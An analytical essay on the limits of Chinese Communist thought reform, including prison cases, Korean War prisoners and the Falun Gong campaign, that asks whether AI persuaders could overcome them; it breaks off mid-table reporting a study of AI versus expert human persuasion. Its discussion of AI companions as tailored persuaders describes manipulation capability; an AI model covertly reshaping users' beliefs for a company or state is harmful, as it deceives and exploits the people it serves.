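# What limited historical thought reform, and whether AI removes those limits

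## What thought reform was and three explanations of its failures

Thought reform is an organised attempt to replace a person's political or moral convictions through confession, study, group pressure and control of daily life. The phrase translates *sixiang gaizao*, the Chinese Communist Party's name for a programme it ran across the country from about the time of its victory in 1949. Study and criticism groups met in schools, factories, offices and villages. The Party put far more effort into reforming three groups: educated Chinese, whose family background it distrusted; prison inmates, including a few Western missionaries, doctors and businessmen; and, during the Korean War of 1950–53, captured United Nations soldiers.

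Two American accounts from around 1960 draw on people who had been through the programme. For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), Lifton, a psychiatrist, interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong, many of the Westerners within days of their release. Schein's *Brainwashing* compared the treatment of civilian prisoners with that of the soldiers in Korea. Most of their witnesses had left China, and Lifton acknowledged that his Chinese subjects were all essentially failures of the programme.

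The Party was optimistic about how far people could change. Marxists expected the right political outlook to come from living as an urban worker, but China had few urban workers. According to Schein, Mao Zedong was recruiting peasants and so had to assume that anyone could learn the outlook. The Party then practised on captured enemy soldiers, whom it needed in its own ranks. It therefore used confessions differently from the Soviet secret police, who wanted them to justify a public trial before eliminating the victim. The Chinese treated confession as one stage in the prisoner's rehabilitation. In a 1942 speech that later Party writers kept quoting, Mao compared the work to an appendicitis operation, which a doctor performs to save the patient.

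### From arrest or enrolment to the final confession

One of Lifton's fullest cases is a French physician he calls Charles Vincent. Five men with revolvers stopped Vincent on a Shanghai street and took him to a detention house. His cell measured eight feet by twelve and already held eight Chinese prisoners. All of them were further along in their own reform and hoped to earn release by speeding up his. They sat him in the middle of the cell and shouted accusations at him, which was known as "struggle". A judge questioned him at night. The first session lasted ten hours, and the judge ordered him chained when he denied being a spy. By the second night Vincent had invented a spy ring, but the judge rejected the story because its details were inconsistent. After eight days and nights without sleep, he would agree to anything.

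About two months in, the judge turned friendly. Vincent's chains came off, he could sleep eight hours, and he began to work at his confession with some energy. Three weeks later he joined the cell's study sessions, which filled ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist text, and each of the others gave an opinion and criticised everyone else's. They had to speak from "the people's standpoint", under which an act was a crime if it could have harmed the Chinese people, whatever the person had intended. Vincent had once mentioned to an American journalist that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery, and this counted as military intelligence. He spent more than two further years rewriting the confession until it was short, concrete and tied to real events, then signed it in front of film cameras. A judge sentenced him to three years, counted them as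 served, and expelled him from China.

Educated Chinese more often underwent thought reform as students than as prisoners. Some enrolled under pressure and others in hope of a job. Lifton's main example is Hu Wei-han, a former student activist who entered a "revolutionary university" outside Peking for a program of about six months, during which nobody beat or chained him. He lived in a group of ten students. Ten such groups made up a class, under a class head and three cadres. (A cadre is a trained official or activist who carries out a party's or state's political work, including thought reform.) For two weeks the students only got to know one another, and Hu was happy. Lectures and all-day discussions followed, and after some weeks things the students had confided in those first days were used to criticize them. Each course in the program ended with a written "thought summary". The last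 summary was a life history of 5,000 to 25,000 characters that began two generations back, and Hu's cadre insisted that it denounce his father. Every member of the group had to sign it.

In Korea, the Chinese army used a less intensive version of thought reform on its prisoners. It separated officers from their men, made prisoners attend lectures and discussions, demanded autobiographies, and rewarded cooperation with food and privileges. Food was a strong incentive, since by Schein's account more than 40 percent of the prisoners had died within their first six months of captivity. The camps got petitions, broadcasts and confessions to germ warfare from the survivors, but almost no change in ideology.

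### How "brainwashing" inflated the programme

Americans came to know thought reform as "brainwashing". Mitchell's *China and the Political Myth of 'Brainwashing'* traces the Chinese expression *xinao*, "to wash the brain", to reformers of the 1890s, who used it to mean something like a modern education. The heroine of a 1904 science-fiction story opens "brain-washing institutes" to wake up her compatriots. Edward Hunter, a journalist and former intelligence agent, brought the word to a wide English readership, first in a Miami newspaper article of September 1950 and then in a book that promised to reveal how the Communists had put an entire nation under "hypnotic control". By 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, was comparing the victim's brain to a phonograph playing someone else's record. The historian of science Rebecca Lemov recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?* that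 when 21 American prisoners said they would rather stay in China than go home, Dulles maintained that their captors had converted them against their will.

This picture wrongly credited the Chinese with a secret science, usually one derived from Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. Schein found the evidence for such a science very doubtful, and thought the methods were well known and far from irresistible. The picture also mistook a signed confession for proof of a changed mind. Lifton likewise rejected the image of total control, though he still ranked thought reform among the most powerful efforts at human manipulation ever undertaken.

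Smith (2019), in *Were Cold Warriors Right about Brainwashing?*, partly defends the Cold War writers. He argues from Chinese-language sources that their descriptions, minus the Orientalism and anti-Communism, often match how the reformers saw their own methods. The reformers may well have meant to remake minds, but this evidence doesn't show how often they succeeded.

### Compliance, recantation, conversion

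To judge whether they did, we need to distinguish three outcomes. *Compliance* is saying or doing what the controller wants, whatever one believes. A *recantation* is a formal statement giving up earlier beliefs, sincere or not. *Conversion* is a change in private conviction that lasts after the pressure ends.

Suppose three prisoners sign the same confession. The first signs to get his chains removed and thinks every line is false. The second comes to believe in prison that he has harmed the Chinese people, but drops the idea a few months after he gets home. The third still believes it ten years later, among neighbours who think him a fool. All three have complied and recanted, but only the third has converted. The second is hard to classify because he was not pretending. Vincent seems to have been close to this case. He told Lifton that he had held "a special kind of belief", which he accepted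 without being fully convinced because disagreement brought trouble.

An observer could not tell these men apart on the day of signing. Even a choice as dramatic as staying in China does not settle the matter. Morris Wills, one of the 21 soldiers who stayed, lived there until 1965 and then went back to the United States (Lemov, Kennaway and Bösel, 2025, *Von ‹harter› zu ‹sanfter› Gehirnwäsche*). The pressure on him had not really ended while he lived under the Party.

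It also matters whether thought reform changed a person's attitudes or values. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a policy. A *value* is a general goal, such as security or equality, that a person uses to rank choices across many situations. A landowner's son who comes to approve of land redistribution has changed an attitude, perhaps because he always cared about rural poverty. If he starts to put the Party ahead of his family when he picks a job, chooses a wife and testifies against his father, he has changed a value. The Party wanted this deeper change in values, and spoke of making a "new man".

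### The argument that AI changes matters

In 1964, Mao told a group of visiting students why China still had so many moderates and even rightists fifteen years after the revolution. In the remarks, which Mitchell quotes, he said that thought work is difficult, that it needs time, and that nobody can force people to wash their brains. These are three different explanations, and they have very different implications for a new attempt with better tools.

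Take time first, along with the other things that the programmes were short of. On the *scarcity explanation*, thought reform ran into a bottleneck, meaning a scarce input that limits what a programme achieves, so that more of it would give better results. The worry about AI builds on this in three premises:

1. The programmes fell short of lasting conversion for want of skilled staff, control over people's surroundings, and time with each person.
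2. AI systems can supply all of these.
3. Once they are supplied, lasting conversion follows.

The history gives some support to the first premise. It took eight cellmates, a judge, an interpreter and a secretary over three years to produce Vincent's confession. Nearly all the Westerners whom the Chinese seemed to win over came from one prison in Peking, which Schein attributed partly to its more skilled and motivated staff. But his paper suggests another explanation. Prisoners who had seen only the orderly Communist takeover of cities like Peking were more willing to trust their captors from the start, so the prison's inmates may have been easier to win over.

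The modern case generalises from everyday life. An advertisement or a leaflet reaches millions of people but changes few of their views by much. A friend or spouse probably influences a person much more, through hours of conversation fitted to that person. If so, the bottleneck in persuasion is personalised interaction time, and no state has been able to give each citizen their own persuader. A chatbot could change that without arguing better than a gifted human. Someone who talks to an AI companion every day for months might be influenced as much as they would be by an opinionated partner, but a company or government would choose the opinions.

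Chatbots already have some of the required properties. *Subtly reshaping your opinions?* (Lachman, 2026) describes their messages as personalised, adaptive and informed by intimate details of the user's life. Lemov calls such highly targeted techniques "hyper-persuasion" and contrasts them with mid-century persuasion, which addressed an amorphous mass. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Lemov says a companion chatbot may hold a profile of a person's psychological makeup, assembled from what that person has given away online, and compares the narrowing of sources on social media to the control of surroundings in brainwashing.

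Another of Lemov's remarks fits the argument less well. Cohen (2025), in *What brainwashing's dark history tells us about the online era*, reports Lemov's view that the CIA's mind-control research programme, MKUltra, never found a recipe for individuals, but that the agency learned from it that mass messaging can shift a small percentage of a population. Shifting a few percent of a country is serious, but it is different from converting a chosen person who does not want to be converted. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* judges hyper-persuasion of individuals unlikely to be a serious threat at present, but asks for more research on long-term influence from AI companions, which is the case the argument depends on.

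The argument depends mostly on the premise that cheap, patient, well-informed persuaders would produce lasting conversion. Any number of them could instead produce only better-written recantations. Both rival explanations predict something like this, for different reasons.

### Coercion and the stability of values

According to the *coercion explanation*, the pressure that produced the signatures also prevented sincere belief. A man in chains has a reason to say the words whether or not they are true. He also stops voicing his doubts, so nobody answers them. Vincent had the right to call in an inspector if a point of doctrine left him unconvinced, but he never would, because it might have set off another struggle. Hu had sympathised with the Communists since his school days and had worked with their underground, but he came out of six months of thought reform hating them. The course was probably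 not the only cause, since he learned during it that the Party had imprisoned his father. Lifton also thought that coercion and moral appeal drew their power from being combined, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coercion simply cancelled the appeal.

If thought reform failed because it was coercive, more staff and longer hours of the same treatment would have produced only more compliance. But an AI companion that people choose to talk to, and can switch off, makes no threats, so it might not face the obstacle that stopped the cadres.

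The *stability explanation* holds that adult values resist change by any means, gentle or brutal. Schein concluded that prisoners genuinely changed only when the prison was effective and they were already predisposed to change. Some of his cases had arrived in China unsure of who they were and what they believed, so the apparent converts may already have been leaning that way. Evolutionary reasoning also supports this explanation, because people whom an untrusted stranger could easily persuade to act against their own interests would have fared badly, so easy methods of doing this should be rare. This argument is weaker when the persuader is a companion the person has come to trust.

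The three explanations make different predictions. The scarcity explanation predicts that, of two similar groups under similar pressure, the one with better persuaders and more hours will contain more people who still believe years after leaving. The coercion explanation predicts that, with hours and skill held fixed, people who are free to leave will show greater persistence than people under threat, meaning that they keep a larger share of the immediate change when it is measured again later. The stability explanation predicts that neither difference will matter much. Even long, skilled and voluntary exposure would shift only some attitudes, values would drift back to where they began, and the few lasting converts would turn out to have been already partly convinced. Checking that last point requires a measurement from before the persuasion started, which the Chinese prisons did not take.

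## How many captives were converted

All three explanations assume that thought reform rarely produced lasting converts, so we start with how many there were. For American soldiers captured in Korea alone, published figures range from one in three to about one in 330, mostly because people counted different things. The evidence is mainly interviews after release, some follow-ups, and the two armies' records on their prisoners.

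### Westerners released through Hong Kong

Lifton typically saw his Western subjects eight or nine times, for two hours each time, before they left for Europe or America. Thirteen of the 25 were missionaries, and only five were American. He sorted them by the beliefs they expressed when he met them and the emotions he thought lay underneath.

Fifteen of the 25 captives were "obviously confused". They could tell that prison had affected them, and they were no longer quite sure what they believed. Vincent, the French physician, was one of them. Eight were "apparent resisters", who crossed the border denouncing their captors. The other two were "apparent converts", who defended the Communists.

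Lifton wrote "apparent" because people often hid a good deal behind their public stance. One resister, a Belgian bishop who had worked in China for more than forty years, told Lifton that he had won in the long run. He did refuse to sign accusations against his church, but he agreed to a compromise confession and said he had been "almost converted" in the early weeks. When Lifton saw him again some years later, the bishop portrayed himself as a clever man who had conceded nothing.

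Even the converts had doubts. A Canadian teacher whom Lifton calls Jane Darrow was released after more than four years in prison and told reporters that the Communists had been right to arrest her. She had decided not to mention her chains, and asked herself how much her captors would want her to say. But she had never managed to think of herself as a spy, even in prison. Three months after her release, she was spending hours with an older friend, an anti-Communist liberal who listened without judging and occasionally pointed out an inconsistency. She admitted to Lifton that she had begun to have doubts.

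Lifton kept in touch with his subjects by letter, sent them a questionnaire, and visited some in 1958. He obtained information about 21 of the 25. Three or four years after release, most were more critical of Communism than before their arrest, and he counted just one "truly successful convert".

The most thorough convert in the sample was a Jesuit priest and scientist whom Lifton calls Father Simon. Simon had expected his order to expel him, but his superiors let him think what he liked, provided he did not proclaim it too loudly. He had almost nobody to talk to except the local businessmen who drove him to distant churches to preach. When a driver heard that Simon had been in China, he would invite him to address a club. Simon would suggest that they talk for a few more minutes first, and the driver never repeated the invitation. After three and a half years of this, Simon still praised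 thought reform, though he now conceded that the Communists sometimes lied. He told Lifton that he would have followed the Party without restriction but for his religion, which the Party wanted him to give up.

Some captives kept the habits of thought reform after they stopped believing in it. Kallmann, a German merchant, called the Communist world unacceptable, but he organised criticism sessions for his wife and children under the slogan "The Democratic Family". At first the children confessed their sins frankly. Later they began to say they had too much homework whenever a session was due.

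Lifton's sample probably contains too few converts. Three apparent converts passed through Hong Kong while he was there. He could not meet Simon until years later, and the other two refused to discuss their experiences with an American psychiatrist. If those two had agreed, he would have had four apparent converts among 27 people. Anyone convinced enough to stay in China, as Darrow had considered doing, would never have reached his office. But he heard about scores of other released Westerners and thought only one or two of them might be lasting converts, so he is unlikely to have missed a large group.

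The stories also changed with retelling. Resisters forgot their concessions, while Simon played down the brutality of his prison. An interviewer who first met them in 1958 would have recorded a sharper division between resisters and converts than Lifton found in Hong Kong.

### Degrees of influence among American civilians

For *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker interviewed 15 Americans about three to five years after their thought reform. They looked for people who had met its full force in a prison and had either changed or successfully resisted. The sample deliberately leaves out ordinary cases, so it cannot yield a conversion rate. It is useful for showing how many different things could lie behind the same confession.

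Almost every prisoner the Chinese released showed some influence, since almost all had confessed to something. Some came home tense or numb but with their politics unchanged, and one man felt almost nothing when he heard that his brother had died. Others had confessed without changing their minds. Those who had managed to confess only to real events tended to feel little guilt. Those who had signed statements they knew were false were often ashamed, and some of them went on lecture tours against Communism to explain themselves.

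A small number returned praising their captors. Some of these had taken on new opinions without giving up their old ones. They kept repeating stock phrases, and within a few weeks to a year they concluded that their captors had forced the opinions on them. Another very small group seemed calmer, used less jargon, and kept judging things by the standards they had learned in prison. They worried that buying a house was self-indulgent, or that they could no longer talk to ordinary people. They dropped friends who now seemed frivolous.

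These people had changed their values as well as their attitudes. They ranked ambition and comfort lower than before and cared more about the poor. But Schein and colleagues found none who had switched their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists. Their politics were no further left than those of many Americans who had never been in a Chinese prison. The Party wanted obedience and a commitment to its objectives, and by that standard the researchers thought it had failed with every American it had tried to reform.

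This finding calls for caution because an American in the late 1950s had a lot to lose by telling a researcher that his loyalty now lay with Peking. The researchers were not disinterested either. Schein had begun this work as an Army psychologist examining returning prisoners, and the book's preface thanks an adviser for sharing his knowledge of psychological warfare. A subject would have found it hard to know where his answers might end up. This worry applies less to those who openly criticised the United States, since they were already facing consequences for it.

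### Chinese students and teachers

The Party mainly wanted to reform Chinese people, but the data on them are much worse than the data on Westerners. Lifton interviewed 15 Chinese refugees, eleven of them through an interpreter. Seven had gone through thought reform at ordinary universities and five at revolutionary colleges; two were soldiers and one was a businessman. A group of refugees could hardly have included a full convert, and none of them fitted his description of one.

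He therefore asked each of them to estimate how the people around them had reacted. Their answers were very consistent, and he drew three types from them. *Zealous converts* felt reborn along with their country. *Resisters* found the programme suffocating but could not say so while they remained in China. *Adapters* were partly convinced and mainly wanted a place in the new society, much as earlier scholars had accepted a new dynasty. Lifton thought that most educated Chinese were adapters, but that many people aged 15 to 22, perhaps a majority, were zealous converts. He thought conversion became rarer with age, and several of his informants put the dividing line at about thirty.

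This is the highest estimate of conversion that any of these researchers offered. It deserves some weight because it came from refugees, who had little reason to exaggerate the appeal of a system they had fled. But they were judging other students by their behaviour in groups where nobody could safely show doubt, so they could have mistaken students who adapted out of fear for converts.

In 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai cited the Party's own figures, from a survey of 141 teachers at four institutes of higher education. Over six years the share of "progressive" teachers had risen from 18 to 41 percent, and the share of "backward" ones had fallen from 28 to 15 percent. Officials presumably assigned these labels based on what the teachers said and did. Even so, after six years and two national campaigns, they classified fewer than half of the teachers as progressive.

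A rough check on how many had been converted came in 1957, when Mao invited intellectuals to criticise the Party. They were slow to believe him, but then they attacked the Party's privileges, its claim to infallibility and Mao himself. A professor at Peking University called the term thought reform "rather repulsive". Students there covered a "Democratic Wall" with protests, although almost 90 percent of students belonged to the Communist Youth Corps, according to two young men who had taken part. The outburst lasted about a month before the Party turned on its critics and they recanted.

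One of the two young men told Lifton that many students had held an almost religious belief in Communism, and that news of the Soviet denunciation of Stalin and the Hungarian uprising had shaken it. By his account, their earlier enthusiasm had been sincere, and they changed their minds again when they learned something new. The episode shows that a lot of dissent had survived thought reform, but it doesn't show what share of people felt it, because nobody knows how many colleagues silently agreed with each critic.

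### American soldiers in Korea

The claim that one prisoner in three collaborated with the enemy came from the US military. According to Time's review of *March to Calumny*, the book's author, sociologist Albert Biderman, attributes the figure to some officials who wanted to prove that the Army needed more discipline. The press seized on it, and commentators took it as proof that Americans had gone soft.

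One in three of the roughly 4,000 prisoners would be more than 1,300 collaborators. Biderman argued that most of what these men had done was trivial or unavoidable. For instance, the camps let prisoners write home only on paper printed with doves of peace, or made them put some propaganda in their letters. The serious collaborators were often the men who had resisted hardest, because they drew more punishment than they could bear and eventually broke. Biderman found twelve men who had succumbed to indoctrination.

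Biderman sympathized with the soldiers, which gave him a reason to define conversion strictly. But even if he missed nine converts for every one he found, the rate would still be only 3 percent. Schein (1963), in *Roles—Not Rules—for the POW*, pointed out that some prisoners had collaborated in every past war, whatever the conditions. A high rate of minor cooperation in Korea, such as the one-in-three figure, therefore doesn't show that the Chinese had found a new way to change minds.

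If Biderman's 4,000 included the 21 Americans who refused to go home, then by his count at least nine of them were not converts. Schein described how a man could refuse repatriation without believing in Communism. The military had told soldiers to give the enemy nothing but name, rank and serial number. Nobody can follow that rule for years, since a prisoner has to answer even when a guard offers him more bean paste. After breaking the rule in small ways, the prisoner felt guilty and was easier to push into larger violations. Eventually his captors could tell him that his own country would treat him as a criminal, so he might as well stay. Schein thought that some of the most dramatic defections happened this way.

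The men's later lives are only weak evidence of whether they had been converted. Morris Wills eventually left China, and so did Clarence Adams, who spent twelve years there and later wrote a memoir. A man who went home after a decade may never have believed, or he may have lost his belief while living in China.

The Chinese seem to have judged their results poor quite early. They had launched an ambitious indoctrination programme for American prisoners at the start of 1951, expecting to find fellow proletarians whom Wall Street had deceived. According to *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War* (Qu, 2023), the commissars soon discovered that many of the prisoners were rallying around the Ku Klux Klan to resist them. Declassified Chinese documents indicate that after mid-1951 the camps had largely given up on conversion and concentrated on controlling the prisoners, by setting them against one another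 and making them punish and police themselves.

These officials had every incentive to report success to their superiors, so their pessimism is more persuasive than an American's would be. The men were held for up to three years, but their captors seriously tried to convert them for perhaps half a year and hardly tried during the two years of camp discipline that followed. Biderman's figure of twelve in 4,000 therefore does not measure the success rate of the methods used on Vincent and Darrow.

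### Chinese soldiers in American hands

The war also allowed Americans to interview Chinese soldiers, who had been through the version of thought reform that the Party used on its own army. Under a US Army contract, Kirkpatrick and Uliassi analysed the interviews in *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (1959). A Chinese soldier had to know the official ideology, say that he agreed with it, and constantly use it aloud to justify or condemn the smallest details of his own and his comrades' conduct.

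Some of the soldiers sympathised with the regime, which made the performance easier. Others did not, but had to adjust anyway. A man could criticise himself in front of his unit because he saw the value of it, or because it kept him out of trouble. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi compared the second kind of man to a child who obeys the rules at school only to avoid displeasing his mother. An earlier study in the same series had found no relation between how well a soldier adapted to the Communist system and how loyal he was.

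If that result is right, the cadres who ran these sessions could learn very little about a man's loyalty from how well he took part. But the evidence is not very strong. The soldiers were prisoners of the army that paid for the research, and some who were loyal to Peking may have hidden it. That would make the measure of loyalty less accurate and any real correlation look weaker.

When the Chinese prisoners chose where to go, 14,342 went to Taiwan and 7,110 returned to China, according to Chang's *The Hijacked War*. Chiang Kai-shek's government presented this as a free vote against Communism and claimed that people on the mainland would do the same if they had the chance. Taken at face value, the result would mean that two-thirds of these soldiers had rejected the beliefs the Party had spent years instilling in them.

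The refusals should not be taken at face value. Qu found that the Americans had tried to turn their Chinese prisoners into "democratic citizens", and that their staunchest opponents drew on the code of an old Chinese secret society, the Paoge. In 1951 the Americans saw that indoctrination was futile and switched to controlling the prisoners' bodies through what Qu calls "crude violence". A prisoner's choice in such a camp is poor evidence of what he believes. The refusals were also not spontaneous. Chang describes Chiang's son, who in effect ran Taiwan's intelligence services, as the mastermind of an operation, dating back to early 1951, to produce defections.

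Some men did reverse their decision. The 7,110 who went back to China included 440 whom the UN side had first listed as refusing to return. Seventy of the 440 asked to go home only in the last two days, while Indian troops were guarding them.

Even a free choice would have reflected more than ideology. Some of the men wept when they reached the Nationalist lines and said they had not seen "our officers" for so long, which suggests that they had served Chiang before the Communists captured them. Those men may never have been converted, so their departure would count as a failure of thought reform, though an unsurprising one. Others may have feared how China would treat a former prisoner. The 7,110 who went back were returning to their homes and families, so their choice is no better evidence that thought reform had worked.

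### How the definition changes the rate

The table puts these counts side by side. The rates are simple divisions, and the totals for soldiers are approximate.

| What counts as success | Captives | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused or converted on release | Westerners in Chinese prisons | 17 of 25 | 68% |
| Defends the captors on release | Westerners in Chinese prisons | 2 of 25 | 8% |
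| Still convinced three to four years later | Westerners in Chinese prisons | 1 of 25 | 4% |
| Any collaboration, however slight | Americans in Korea | press figure | 33% |
| Refuses to go home | Americans in Korea | 21 of 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Succumbs to indoctrination, in Biderman's recount | Americans in Korea | 12 of 4,000 | 0.3% |
| Refuses to go home | Chinese in UN camps | 14,342 of 21,450 | 67% |

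For the same 25 people, the conversion rate falls from 68 to 4 percent as the definition of conversion becomes stricter. Refusal to go home is an especially poor measure. By that standard, the American-run camps were more than a hundred times as effective at conversion as the Chinese ones, even though the Americans had abandoned indoctrination because it did not work.

The closest measure of actual conversion is the 4 percent figure for Westerners in prison. For the soldiers, the nearest figure is Biderman's 0.3 percent, but it has no comparable follow-up. The scarcity explanation would predict this gap, since the civilians got years of close attention from cellmates and interrogators while the soldiers got some months of lectures. But many of the civilians were missionaries who had chosen to live in China and loved it, so the stability explanation can also account for the gap.

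The gap between the prison and camp rates may not be real. One convert among 25 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 20 percent. That range assumes a random sample, which Lifton did not have. If the true rate in the prisons had been 0.3 percent, as in the camps, a sample of 25 would include at least one convert about 7 percent of the time.

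## Trained staff and the supply of skilled persuasion

According to the scarcity explanation, the programmes ran short of close individual attention, which Westerners in prison received but soldiers in Korea did not. A rough measure is how many hours of skilled attention a programme can give each person. Unskilled hours may achieve little, since a bored or ignorant instructor can talk at length without answering anyone's doubts. Lectures are a poor substitute for individual attention because two people rarely hold on to a belief for the same reason.

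Even the well-organised programmes had few staff per participant. Hu Wei-han's class at the revolutionary university had about a hundred students, one class head and three cadres. If all four had spent ten hours a day talking to students one at a time, each student would have got 24 minutes a day. Study and criticism took up most of Hu's day, so nearly all of the pressure on him came from other students. In Lifton's prison cases, cellmates applied this pressure.

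Using prisoners to reform each other cost the Party almost nothing, and the supply of reformers grew with the number of prisoners. But these reformers were amateurs with their own reasons for taking part. In *The Compelling Ideal*, a history of Chinese prisons, Jan Kiely found that prisoners under every government soon learned that a show of repentance could bring better treatment or release. A cellmate who wanted to go home needed the newcomer to confess, whether or not the newcomer believed the confession.

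In Beijing after 1949, the Party also tried to reform people whom Marxists called the "lumpenproletariat", interning those accused of prostitution, begging and petty crime in reformatories. Smith's *Thought Reform and the Unreformable* (2013) draws on the records of these reformatories. The staff wrote in detail about inmates who opposed and defied the government, but explicitly labelled them non-enemies. The staff took the defiance as evidence of how badly feudalism, imperialism and capitalism had damaged the nation, and so of how much it needed a revolution.

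On this reading, no number of resisters could count against the programme, because staff considered inmates who gave in to be reformed and took resistance as a sign that more reform was needed. Staff who reason this way will always think they are short of staff, whether or not better instructors could have persuaded the resisters.

The legal scholar Jerome Cohen writes in *Xinjiang and “re-education”* that attempts to impose thought reform on prisoners had largely faded by 1957. By then the captors were relying more on conventional punishment and had more realistic views of what thought reform could accomplish.

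### The campaign to "transform" Falun Gong

Around 2000 the Party began another large attempt at thought reform, using instructors who worked on people one at a time. Its main targets were practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual practice based on meditative exercises and the teachings of its founder, Li Hongzhi. The Party had banned the practice in July 1999.

The political scientist James Tong put the number of Falun Gong practitioners before the ban at between 2.3 million and about 80 million (Congressional-Executive Commission on China roundtable, *China's Policies Toward Spiritual Movements*, 2010). Nobody had kept a membership list. Even the lowest figure was far more than the courts could handle. In 1998 they had processed about 74,000 cases of the kinds that prosecutors later brought against Falun Gong. At that rate, 2.3 million cases would have taken 31 years.

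The government therefore announced that it would not punish ordinary practitioners and would be lenient with organisers who renounced the practice. The more serious offenders among the organisers also had to earn merit, for example by persuading other members to leave, so the Party was recruiting reformers from the people it wanted to reform, as in the prisons.

This worked if the aim was to clear Falun Gong from public view. Practitioners had gathered every morning at some 28,000 sites, and Tong said these gatherings had virtually disappeared. The chief prosecutors of 29 of China's 31 provinces listed Falun Gong as a major law-enforcement problem in 1999, but only two did in 2008.

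Changing what Falun Gong practitioners believed was harder. The Party called this work "transformation through re-education" and gave it to the 610 Offices, a network of security units named after their founding date, June 10, 1999. A 2014 feature in the Chinese newspaper Southern Weekly gives a rare account of how one office worked. It disappeared from the paper's website soon after publication, and the human-rights group Dui Hua has translated it. The feature profiles Cheng Dongxiao, who ran the 610 Office in a district of Nanjing and had spent 15 years converting members of Falun Gong and other banned groups.

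Cheng's office held "study classes" of 10 to 20 people, which lasted about three months. Members lived in guesthouse-style rooms. Attendants, some of them laid-off workers earning 100 yuan a day, stayed with them 24 hours a day. During the day, each member had one or more instructors to himself, which Cheng compared to a graduate student meeting with an adviser. To finish, members had to write statements of guarantee, repentance and severed ties, as well as five essays on subjects such as how the group had harmed them.

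Good instructors were hard to find. At first the staff preached about the law, which had little effect. From 2002 they argued from the groups' own scriptures and looked for contradictions in them, so they had to know the texts better than the believers did. Cheng said he had read them several dozen times. One deputy dozed off whenever he tried to read them, and soon moved to a job with a neighbourhood committee. Some members were intellectuals who could quote the classics, and Cheng admitted that his staff occasionally lost arguments.

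Cheng put the relapse rate at 70 to 80 percent, about the same as for drug addicts. This is a problem for the scarcity explanation, since few programmes have ever given an adult a personal instructor for three months. But Cheng had a reason to stress relapse, because he was promoting a gentler alternative, a centre where former members could meet and talk. He may also have been speaking of the whole country rather than his own classes. He partly blamed the instructors, some of whom he thought could not teach, which fits the scarcity explanation. But he also blamed what happened afterwards. People went home with nothing to do, and when they fell ill or ran into trouble, they turned to the group again.

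In 2010 the Chinese Communist Party began a three-year national campaign to transform more Falun Gong practitioners and prevent relapses. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Communist Party Calls for Increased Efforts To "Transform" Falun Gong Practitioners* (2011) describes the campaign using fourteen Chinese documents, most of them by local officials. Officials were to set targets and sign "responsibility agreements" in the first year, then train a professional corps of cadres and a volunteer "help and education" corps in the second. The third year was for long-term arrangements to return people to society.

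The plans came close to assigning a team to each individual. Officials in the town of Tianwen wanted small groups to go into practitioners' villages and homes. In Jiyuan, each local business had to set up its own small group and write an individual plan for every employee not yet transformed. The labour-camp administration in Jiangxi province told its police to study psychology, sociology, medicine and religion.

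Local governments also set targets. Ruichang aimed to halve the number of practitioners who were still untransformed at the end of 2009, and to keep "recidivists" and "unstable people" to no more than 10 percent of those it had transformed. Hefei wanted to transform 70 percent within three years, according to China Brief's *The Learning Curve*. The paper also cites the asylum application of a woman who had been in a Henan labour camp, who reported that the warden told her the camp would receive 10,000 yuan for every believer it transformed. *The Learning Curve* also traces some of the campaign's officials to later posts in Xinjiang.

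If Cheng's estimate was right, the real relapse rate was seven or eight times Ruichang's ceiling. Officials facing that gap can hide relapses more easily than prevent them. A sociologist in Nanjing, whom the newspaper calls Zhang Jing, studied the work in 13 counties and cities of the surrounding province. Zhang had belonged to a banned group until Cheng converted her. She found that officials at every level cared only about the conversion rate, which led them to file false reports and exaggerate their success. The official counts of people transformed are therefore nearly worthless as evidence of conversion.

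The best evidence on the outcome is indirect. Cook (2017), in *Falun Gong*, a report for the advocacy group Freedom House, estimated that the state was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the campaign and that at least 7 to 10 million people still practised. One of the two calculations behind the second figure is weak because it applies a 10 percent return rate to the 70 to 100 million people said to have practised in 1999, and that rate comes from a target officials were supposed to meet rather than a measurement. The other relies on figures from a Falun Gong website. Cook's more convincing evidence comes from local governments in Zhejiang and Hunan, which wrote in 2013 of Falun Gong's "resurgence" and "expansion" in their areas and had little reason to invent this.

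Noakes and Ford (2015), in *Managing Political Opposition Groups in China*, argue that the campaign's poor results helped keep it going, because the Party had put in more than a decade of work that it could not recover and was unwilling to stop with so little to show for it. The record of the Washington roundtable lists Ford as a Falun Gong practitioner and a volunteer for the group's information centre, so she is not a neutral observer. But Cheng, who was on the other side, said that severe measures had made the problem more serious.

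The campaign probably failed in some places for lack of staff. A 610 director from the northeast complained to Cheng of having four people to deal with more than 60,000 members. Understaffing is less able to explain the relapse rate, because people who had finished a study class had already received the skilled persuasion that was in short supply. Coercion can also explain the relapse rate. According to Cook, the usual methods in detention included beatings, sleep deprivation and shocks from electric batons. One former labour-camp inmate told Southern Weekly that members in the camp sang and recited scripture together so loudly that they "raised the roof".

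### AI persuaders against skilled humans

A language model would solve Cheng's recruiting problem, since every copy of it would know the scriptures equally well. It would also have to argue as well as a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

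In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. The software then paired each of them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The two exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, and the person then gave a new rating. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group, who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

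The researchers looked for skilled human opponents in three groups. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the ten policy positions. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

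| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
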